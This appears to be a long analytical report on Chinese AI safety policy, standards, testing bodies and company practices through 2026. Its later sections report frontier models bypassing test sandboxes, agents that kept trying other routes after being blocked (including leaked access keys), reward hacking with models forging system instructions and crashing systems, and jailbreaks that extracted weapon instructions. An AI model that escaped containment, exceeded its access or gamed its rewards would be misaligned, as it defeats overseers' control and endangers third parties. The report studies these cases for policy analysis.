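Most Chinese national standards are recommendations, but companies would have to comply with the mandatory standard for agent safety. Brian Tse told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. A 90-page report on agents by TC260, which maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, gives some idea of what regulators might require. Most of the threats are ordinary security problems, such as data leaks. A standard built on the report would make it harder for hackers to hijack an agent, and might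 also catch one that ignored its instructions. It would probably do little about a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen, because that danger comes from the model's knowledge rather than its actions on a computer.

Some policy experiments may start locally, because China often tries out policies that way before adopting them nationwide. Ng and her colleagues had identified six provincial jurisdictions with policies on AGI or large models by 2024, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. The policies were mainly meant to promote development but also had provisions on safety testing.

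Regulators could extend the national system to cover catastrophic risk fairly quickly, since the register and the assessments already exist. Critics of the Party would have reasons both to welcome and to fear this. The China Media Project considers key parts of the Chinese state's approach to AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". If officials gained stronger powers to stop chatbots from helping with pathogens, they could also use those powers to stop chatbots from discussing Xinjiang.

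### An institute without staff

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, has no role in this filing system, though foreigners often cite it as a sign of Chinese commitment. It made its debut in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. (MIRI's memo gives a June date, which is wrong. June was the month in which Singer and colleagues published their study of it.)

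Singer and colleagues trace the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute to the autumn of 2023. Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley summit that November, and a small group of Chinese experts with government and foreign connections wanted one too. Several of them had signed international warnings about catastrophic AI risk that year. The first public hint came in June 2024 at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre, where Chinese panellists responded warmly when the US-based researcher Max Tegmark raised the subject. The Third Plenum's clause on AI *anquan* followed in July, and some observers read it as a sign that an institute was coming.

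Rival groups then competed for the role. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and several websites claimed to represent China's institute. In September 2024 Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". He later led a separate safety institute for the city of Beijing. There was no official announcement for months.

CnAISDA is a network, which let the government avoid choosing among the rival institutions. It brings together Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and others, and each keeps its own work and identity. The unusual member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is under the industry ministry and has little experience in AI. The center provides support services to more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and does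 testing for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it either handles administration or represents development interests against safety interests.

Tsinghua is the centre of the network, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua are among CnAISDA's leading figures. Its public champion is Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now runs a Tsinghua research centre. She announced CnAISDA in Paris and in a Hong Kong newspaper, though its website did not mention her in mid-2025.

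The English name puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

CnAISDA's founding document is more explicit about catastrophe than any of China's binding rules. It calls for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. The French and Indian institutes, announced a month earlier, did not mention advanced AI that might be hard to control. In its stated aims, the Chinese body was closer to the original purpose of the British and American institutes than some of its democratic counterparts were.

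CnAISDA had almost no means to act on those words. In 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Fu wrote that the Chinese government had supported CnAISDA, but Singer and colleagues could not tell which part of the government had done so. In a follow-up article that October, AI Frontiers reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed the government's backing, though CnAISDA still lacked staff and money.

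A sceptic could argue that a government would create a body with an English website and no budget mainly to get a seat at foreign meetings. Singer and colleagues partly agree, but say the experts seem sincere and now have a better platform. They expected any real influence to come through the member institutions, several of which already tested models, though the quality of that testing was sometimes unclear.

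Little evidence suggests that CnAISDA took on a domestic role in 2026. No headline in Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, mentioned it between May and the end of October, although the headlines covered Xi's speech, the new framework and the talks with Washington. Headlines are weak evidence because they can easily leave out short items, and the activities of CnAISDA's members are more informative. When Concordia and Carnegie helped to organise a workshop on AI crises alongside the Munich Security Conference, Concordia listed two Tsinghua centres, under their own names, as the Chinese partners. Two of the leaders on CnAISDA's website, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Wei Kai of CAICT, took senior posts in a new group that writes Chinese standards.

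### TC260's working group

TC260 announced that group, its AI Safety Working Group, on 20 March 2026. Until then, a special group that also handled other new technologies, such as quantum computing, had done most of TC260's work on AI safety. Besides his call to anticipate frontier risks, Zhou, the chair, proposed at the first meeting that countries explore recognising each other's test results. Mutual recognition would matter to Sheehan's "safety in parallel" because it requires each side to know how the other tests.

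Concordia AI reads the new group as a sign that TC260 gives AI safety higher priority and may write standards faster. As a test, it suggested watching whether and when the group would produce a new plan of standards, since TC260 had not updated its January 2025 plan after the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework came out.

A sceptic would look at what TC260 has asked the group to do first. In April it listed six priorities for 2026:

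- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature organisations' AI security is
- services that imitate human interaction
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

None of the six items mentions weapons or loss of control, although work on agents and guardrails could touch on both. The list seems to repeat the concerns of ordinary regulators, which suggests that Zhou's interest in frontier risk has not yet set the group's agenda.

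Concordia AI joined this group soon after reporting on the group's creation, and disclosed this in its newsletter. Membership should give Concordia better information about the drafting, but also a reason to present the group as important.

### CAICT's ranking and its benchmark

Wei Kai's institution, the think tank CAICT, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a 58-page report published on 24 November 2025. Concordia AI and Ding, in *ChinAI #343*, both name CAICT as the report's author. The report matters because CAICT has a central role in national standards, testing and companies' safety pledges.

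CAICT ranked risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Risks that were severe, likely and already present in current systems came first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority, since they are likely but do limited harm. Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI would be extremely severe, but CAICT considered them unlikely in the near term and the technology immature, so it ranked them below data leaks. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

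This method can go wrong for rare disasters. If a data leak had a 90 per cent chance of happening this year and would do one unit of harm, while loss of control had a one-in-a-thousand chance and would do 100,000 units, the expected harm would be 0.9 units for the leak and 100 for loss of control. Ranking the risks by expected harm would then reverse CAICT's order. CAICT could reply that nobody can estimate such a small probability, and that detailed rules for systems that do not exist yet would probably be bad rules. That is a reasonable argument for delaying rules, but a weaker one for delaying research, which takes years to produce results.

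Concordia thought the report covered frontier risks unevenly. CAICT had done substantial work on hacking. It tested 15 open-source coding models and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts who used the models obtained working attack code in almost a third of attempts. But the report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia because CAICT's president had publicly stressed those dangers. A sceptic would also point to CAICT's own observation that Chinese safety tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones give more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions.

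Less than three months later, CAICT moved in the other direction. On 10 February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests launched in 2024 to measure content safety, resistance to attack and safety in use. The new version added tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance, as well as a frontier category that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

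Concordia AI said this formally integrated frontier risks into the framework of one of China's most prominent state-backed testers. It found the change notable because the results CAICT published during 2025 had narrowed to two subjects, hallucinations and the security of coding models. But the frontier tests had not yet started, and Concordia could not tell when they would. CAICT's first results for 2026 were about agents that run on users' own devices, and the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks.

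CAICT also publishes its results without naming the models. That probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it prevents customers and foreign governments from learning which models failed. A regulator could change this by making the frontier tests a condition of filing with the CAC. The ranking and the benchmark are compatible, and together they suggest that CAICT's specialists expect loss of control to become a practical problem eventually but don't think it is one yet.

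### The regulator's warnings of September 2026

By September 2026 a CAC official was describing loss of control as a present risk, whereas CAICT had treated it nine months earlier as a long-term one. Wang Lihong, deputy head of the regulator's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five challenges from AI at a press conference on 1 September. She said that incidents at several technology giants had highlighted the risk of losing control, because some frontier models had bypassed their sandboxes (the closed environments in which developers test them) and reached real systems outside, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*.

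Nine days later, Concordia's newsletter ran a headline, apparently about the same remarks, saying that the regulator had flagged loss-of-control and "AIxBio" risks, the latter meaning dangers where AI and biology overlap. Global Times gives a milder account of the biological risk. It reports that Wang said AI had lowered barriers to entry in biology and genetics, which could lead to more violations of research ethics. Those might include making a pathogen, but they might equally include an unapproved experiment on embryos.

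The fifth challenge gives sceptics more support. Wang called it "technological hegemony" and complained of export controls, and of countries that publish misleading test reports on AI models to discredit others. American government testers had published unfavourable results on DeepSeek. If the CAC regards foreign safety tests as propaganda, persuading it to accept their findings will be hard, whatever it thinks about sandboxes.

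The incidents she described had also mostly happened to American companies, so they were easy to warn about. By then, though, the problem had reached China, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox run by Britain's AI Security Institute in August, The Standard reported. An AFP article in Hürriyet Daily News, *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, attributed Beijing's change of tone mainly to the hacking ability of the best models. A small team of programmers in California had said it used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, the app much of China uses for messages and payments. Fear of an attack on its own networks gives the Chinese government a strong reason to act on cyber risk, whether or not it worries about rogue AI.

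Some experts close to the CAC had gone further. The regulator organises the World Internet Conference, and in November 2025 a conference committee published a report on threats to "even human survival". Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge professor who disputes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They proposed international emergency procedures, including suspending risky experiments and halting the use of dangerous models. Concordia AI thought the report could influence the CAC, but noted that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. It concluded that experts, not political leaders, were still driving the discussion of frontier risk there.

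### Drafts of an AI law

A national AI law could require the tests that today's rules leave out. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. Legal scholars have written their own drafts, which have no official force.

The most active group, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, outlined a fourth version of its model law in spring 2026. It would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures, and would apply the same duties to agents. In the same period, scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, who published a rival draft in 2024, called for safety standards, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. A third group, at Nanjing University, produced a shorter "basic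 law" in April that would ban uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance and leave most details to later regulations.

Concordia AI sees growing recognition of extreme risks among leading legal scholars, and thinks any national law is now more likely to cover them. Some drafters have worked with more than one group, which may help the drafts converge. A sceptic would answer that scholars do not pass laws, and Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that many of their debates seemed to have little influence on policy. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe" because such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

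Official signals have shifted somewhat since then. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. He was speaking to diplomats, and research into legislation can last for years.

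The most radical proposal comes from Zhou Hui, who led work on the Academy's model law. In an essay that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, he cited scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He wanted the State Council to have legal authority to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

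China's leaders could probably stop a company's project today without such a law, because they already have power over technology companies. The law would add a duty to act under publicly defined conditions. Somebody would then have to test for those conditions, and CAICT had only begun to design that testing.

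## Do Chinese AI companies act as if the risk were real?

No Chinese law or mandatory standard yet requires tests for catastrophic risk, so developers decide for themselves whether to run them. Their voluntary actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their compliance with the CAC's content rules. Until mid-2026, companies mostly made promises, and they had kept few of those that outsiders could check. Since then, three developers have taken steps that required some sacrifice.

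### Promises since Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would test for severe risks and when it would judge them intolerable. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, was one of the Chinese signatories. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in Seoul that safety might not be the most urgent problem but was extremely important and needed early preparation, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*.

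The Chinese pledge of December 2024 closely resembled the Seoul text. Its 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek, promised to set up dedicated safety teams, red-team their models and strengthen data security. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, companies renewed the pledge under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek did not take part. It may have changed its mind about the pledge, or it may only have missed the event.

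In October 2025 AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled that year, to at least 12, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent check by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk. It covers evidence up to 3 June 2026 and grades three Chinese companies: Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. None had published a safety framework, which was the main promise Zhipu had made in Seoul two years earlier.

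Companies have made more progress in publishing test results, though from a low base. Of the 13 leading developers in Concordia's 2025 edition, nine had published technical reports, ZDNet Korea reported. Only three of those reports included specific safety results, and none of the results covered weapons or loss of control. In the 2026 edition, five of ten developers had reported safety results with at least one model. The two editions examined different numbers of companies, so the comparison is only approximate.

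The research firm SemiAnalysis counted models instead of companies and reached a much less favourable figure. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those results were available by launch. General claims that a company had tested a model didn't count.

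Both figures can be right, because a developer that tests its flagship but releases dozens of smaller versions without publishing test results meets Concordia's standard and does badly in SemiAnalysis's count. SemiAnalysis's count also goes back to 2021, before most companies anywhere published such tests. A more important finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control together. Companies may have run such tests privately, but the Seoul commitments were meant to let outsiders see how developers handle these dangers.

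### Shanghai AI Lab's framework

The closest Chinese equivalent to the frameworks promised in Seoul is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab published in July 2025, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models based on it.

The tests cover seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. For each one, researchers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. If a model is below the yellow line, in the green zone, its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. If it is between the lines, in the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict access. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or release. All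 the recent models in the 2025 tests fell in the green and yellow zones.

The researchers used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers saw this as part of a convergence between Chinese and Western methods, since Chinese researchers had previously done little work on risks such as deception. In February 2026 the laboratory added tests of agents that gradually expand their own memory and tools, and of models trying to copy themselves with limited resources. It also observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

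This framework's suspension rule could commit developers to costly restraint, but only if they adopt it. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no framework by June 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them follows Shanghai AI Lab's process internally. The law doesn't require them to. In an interview quoted by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, says that China's frontier AI regulation depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

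### What tests of the models found

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 15 developers, including American ones. It gives each model a risk index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The index evidently reflects safeguards as well as dangerous abilities, because OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, though highly capable, had consistently low scores in 2025.

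The first results, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, showed risk rising over the previous year. The highest risk index reached by any model rose by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. This measure can never fall, because it records only the riskiest model so far, and it is a poor guide to the typical model. Risk in models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax spiked early and then declined, which suggests that these companies improved their safeguards.

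Concordia AI reported that loss-of-control safety stagnated in the first quarter of 2026, while misuse safeguards improved. One possible explanation is that developers know how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests and have commercial and legal reasons to do it. They have less experience training a model not to deceive its operators or resist shutdown, and fewer customers ask for it. The finding covers the industry as a whole, so it isn't evidence that Chinese developers neglect loss of control more than American ones.

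When Concordia reported the severalfold rise in risk indices in August 2026, multiple models had also crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform three weeks earlier. Unless it rescored the older models with the new method, the change could account for part of the increase.

The 15 coding models that CAICT tested in July 2025 came from only three companies: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Even by the standards of this Chinese state body, 11 of the models were medium or high risk. It rated three others low risk and one "controllable", its best rating. CAICT usually doesn't name most of the models it tests, which spared the companies public pressure to improve.

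CAICT also reported results suggesting that reasoning models brought new problems. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1. When testers tried to induce harmful output from another Chinese reasoning model, the rate of such output rose by 200 per cent.

Outsiders found weak safeguards too. In late 2025, the China Media Project got dangerous instructions, including some for a biological weapon, from R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after they tried one such prompt. American government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them, according to Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*. These tests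 show that some of China's best-known companies had left simple gaps in their safeguards that their American rivals had mostly closed, though they don't show that a criminal could carry out the instructions.

### Restraint in 2026

Better safeguards may require little sacrifice from a company. In 2026, three Chinese developers made or promised larger sacrifices, such as withholding a model, making it less capable or giving up computing power for safety research.

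Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said the model's hacking skills had improved faster than it expected, and the model's score on one test of exploiting software flaws rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, Zhipu therefore withheld the model's weights for about two weeks to do more safety evaluation. It offered access through its own products in the meantime. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes this first stage more narrowly, as a limited release to trusted partners.

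Zhipu and Chinese security teams also used the technology to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and began notifying their maintainers. This helped defenders somewhat before attackers could download the model. But two weeks is a small sacrifice, and the extra work does not seem to have achieved much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They published their analysis through Anthropic, a competitor that gains from the contrast with its own models, so independent replication would be useful.

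Moonshot gave up more capability with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed hacking-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

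This is the best recent example of a Chinese developer holding back a model's abilities, because the company quantified what it gave up. However, nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figure. The new model also still beat its predecessor, so the company only slowed the growth of its models' hacking skills.

Moonshot's motive is also uncertain. A week before the announcement, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot planned to let anyone in the world download the model, so the company had a legal reason to weaken it. However, developers filter training data well before release, so Moonshot probably made the decision before the draft appeared, although it may have known the rules were coming.

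In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced a separate department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. Yan Lin leads it and reports directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. The department will write rules for model behaviour, run safety tests and build safeguards, focusing particularly on agents and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Chinese media described Seed as the first frontier laboratory in China to create such a department, since developers had usually left safety to corporate compliance staff.

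Much of the department consists of the existing Responsible AI team and some staff who had worked on chat models. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reported that ByteDance also committed to adding ten researchers and promised computing power comparable to what teams building frontier models receive. The computing power would cost more than the researchers, if ByteDance provides it. Seed's staff reportedly regard safety as a core ability that determines whether companies can deploy models at scale, so ByteDance may expect the investment to pay for itself.

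The new department is separate from one that ByteDance reportedly formed in August. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the August department grew out of a data team and mainly collects, generates and checks training data, so counting both as evidence of concern about catastrophic risk would be a mistake.

If the reports about Seed are correct, the companies that promised dedicated safety teams in December 2024 had gone almost two years without creating a separate safety department in their frontier laboratories. They may have kept the promise with smaller teams or compliance staff, but staff responsible for compliance with the CAC's content rules have little reason to study whether a model can deceive its testers.

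### Agents that exceeded their limits

Chinese companies have now had incidents of their own. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, the research group Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts by AI agents on Tencent's cloud service to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. The information was harmless, such as which entrances people commonly use at parks and zoos. When Amap blocked the agents, they tried other methods, including access keys they found in public code, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. Most attempts failed, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had broken through Amap's main defences.

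The researchers also put hidden text on a website inviting the agents to send messages. Some did, and one said its job was to check map information but declined to give more details, citing security (TechRadar, *Thanks again for your help!*, 2026).

Tencent acknowledged the unintended behaviour two days after Swarmchasers published its report. The company said that the agents came from its evaluations of other developers' models, not its own Hunyuan models, and that it was tightening network controls and monitoring. The researchers could not establish which models had controlled the agents, so the episode is weak evidence about the safety of Tencent's models. But it shows that Tencent had not contained its tests properly. It did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

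Technical papers from Chinese laboratories describe similar problems during training, including reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way its developers didn't intend. Alex Colville, who now works at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed these papers in October 2026. His *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* found that Xiaomi, Zhipu and DeepSeek all described agents that used network access to look for answers outside the test environment. DeepSeek's model reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access through other channels, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during early testing.

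None of these papers reports that a model broke out of a properly secured environment or attacked an outside company, and Colville found no independent evidence of either. An Alibaba paper ranked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the most inclined to try to leave the test environment to look for answers, but Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba was comparing its own product with a rival's, and it did not measure whether any attempt succeeded.

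At least some Chinese developers have publicly described the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack, but knowing about it has not made them less ambitious. Colville notes that Tang Jie of Zhipu has named superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as his company's goals.

### Do Chinese companies disclose less?

Kyle Chan thinks Chinese laboratories stay quiet because they fear for their reputation, the Khaleej Times reported. The SemiAnalysis figure seems to support him, but the firm gave no comparable count for American developers, so the figure can't show a difference between the two countries.

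The Future of Life Institute's index is more useful here because it applies the same questions to every company. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Zhipu and Alibaba a D, and DeepSeek a D-. The Chinese companies therefore disclose much less than the three leading American developers. But xAI also received a D and Meta a D+, so American companies differ among themselves as much as they differ from Chinese ones.

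Chinese companies vary in how secretive they are. Zhipu and four American companies answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and France's Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Colville considers DeepSeek the most forthcoming Chinese laboratory about its agents' misbehaviour and MiniMax the least. DeepSeek published a detailed technical paper but did not answer the survey, which suggests that a company can be open with other engineers and uninterested in answering a foreign campaign group.

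Chan emphasizes reputation, whereas Colville stresses the channels for reporting. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either, so the main difference is in disclosure that the law doesn't require. The public first heard about the Hugging Face attack from the victim, before OpenAI published its own account. Colville thinks a Chinese victim would be less likely to go public, because its incident reports also go to the authorities.

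Zhipu's experience with GLM-5.3 supports Colville's view. The company built a public ledger of the software flaws its model had found, and said the ledger listed only flaws that were already public. It later took the ledger down, and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state databases. Tencent's admission is also consistent with his view, since it came only after foreign researchers had published their evidence.

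China has few recorded AI incidents. An outside tester with regular access to Chinese laboratories could show whether this is because the models are safer, because they are weaker or because incidents go unreported, but Fangcun AI is one of the few independent testers in the country.

### American companies or an absolute standard?

The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, the Beijing scientist who has warned about human extinction. They graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using fixed standards instead of ranking the companies against one another. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

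| Company | Country | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C (2.01) | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D- (0.88) | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | C- | F | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | F | D- | F |
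| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American-owned developers 1.78, a difference of about one full grade. But Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than xAI overall and higher than Meta on current harms. They failed the category that covers tests for dangerous abilities, where even xAI got a D-. This split matches the priorities of Chinese regulators. The reviewers wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their regulatory environment, and called leaving existential safety to the government "complete passivity".

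No company does well in absolute terms. The highest overall grade is a C+, and no company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems far more capable than today's. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. An American company with a detailed framework that has abandoned its promise to stop may differ less from a Chinese company with no framework than the grades suggest.

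The index has weaknesses as a measure of Chinese conduct. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents, so a company that tests carefully and publishes nothing gets a poor grade. Fangcun's chief executive believes this is partly true of DeepSeek. The institute also left out ByteDance and Moonshot, and collected its evidence before the restraint and incidents of the second half of 2026.

Chinese companies' approach to frontier risk has changed since 2023, when Concordia found it largely passive. Three years later, one of them had deliberately weakened a model's hacking skills. But between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the institute's grades, Zhipu fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 against mistaking relative progress in China for a high absolute level of concern or action.

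The right baseline depends on the decision. An American official who wants to know whether stricter rules would give careless Chinese rivals an advantage needs to compare the two countries. The leading American companies take more precautions than Chinese ones, though the American industry's overall record is unimpressive. xAI's poor grades are irrelevant to a public health official who wants to know whether a new Chinese model could help someone grow a pathogen. That official needs the results of a biological test on that model, which Chinese developers seldom publish.

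## Is releasing open-weight models a sign of recklessness?

China's leading developers often publish their models' weights, or trained parameters, and nobody can recall them afterwards. If a later test showed that a new model could help someone grow a pathogen, the warning might come too late. Anyone who argues that China is cautious about frontier AI risk has to explain why these companies keep publishing weights and why the state encourages them.

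### What a developer gives up

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, monitor for suspicious use, close accounts and fix faults. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that other people run. Users can also undo the safety training by training the model further on examples in which it answers the kinds of request it had learned to refuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, warns that neither safeguards nor existing regulations can contain the resulting risks. It still supports open release where credible evidence shows that developers can mitigate those risks.

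Chinese developers seldom publish such evidence, and users don't always need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that people could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards by asking again, according to Colville's newsletter AI Under Heaven.

These models improved quickly that summer. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day, a first for a Chinese model. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. In June the US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, so a Chinese company was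 giving away an ability close to one that Washington had put under export control.

That contrast is the best argument that Beijing is indifferent to the danger. DT Next's *Risk and reward*, a July 2026 opinion column, makes a version of this argument. It argues that Americans see AI as something like nuclear weapons, while the Chinese see it as something like nuclear energy, a technology to sell and share. The columnist had suspected that Beijing was using free models only to undercut Silicon Valley. The open release of a model as strong as K3 made him more confident that the Chinese really see AI as a normal technology.

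Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* draws a narrower conclusion that fits the evidence better: officials evidently did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They may have thought the danger was small, or that it was serious but outweighed by the benefits.

### Why companies publish their models

Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) offers five explanations for open release and notes that several may apply at once. The commercial ones have little to do with attitudes to risk. A little-known laboratory gets publicity from a free model. Developers abroad can test it, adapt it and keep their own data private, which makes them more willing to trust a Chinese supplier. Chips are also scarce, and a company without enough of them to serve millions of users can still reach those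 users if they run the model on their own hardware.

Free models don't cover their own costs, though. Graylin heard in Shanghai that Chinese customers pay little for text services, so laboratories increasingly depend on revenue from abroad. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to Moonshot's technicians, their research team favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed models. ByteDance publishes some models and keeps others closed. Alibaba, long a leader in open models, released its third proprietary one in April 2026, Taipei Times (2026) reported. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that closing models was a business decision. If money explains why Alibaba now keeps some models closed, its earlier openness is weak evidence that it did not fear misuse.

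American and European companies publish weights too. Chinese laboratories relied early on Meta's open Llama models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. In spring 2025, *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (Frazier, Brooks and Patja) discussed OpenAI's plan to release an open-weight model as part of a sudden shift towards openness. The Future of Life Institute gave France's Mistral, known for its open models, a lower overall grade than any of the three Chinese companies it assessed.

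China's best models are often open, while the strongest American models are closed. American companies also have commercial reasons for keeping their models closed, because most of them charge for access to recover the cost of training. Their closed models may be safer for the public without being evidence of greater concern about risk. The comparison with the West weakens the claim that openness is reckless in itself, but it doesn't justify releasing a model as capable as Kimi K3 on the same terms as a much weaker one.

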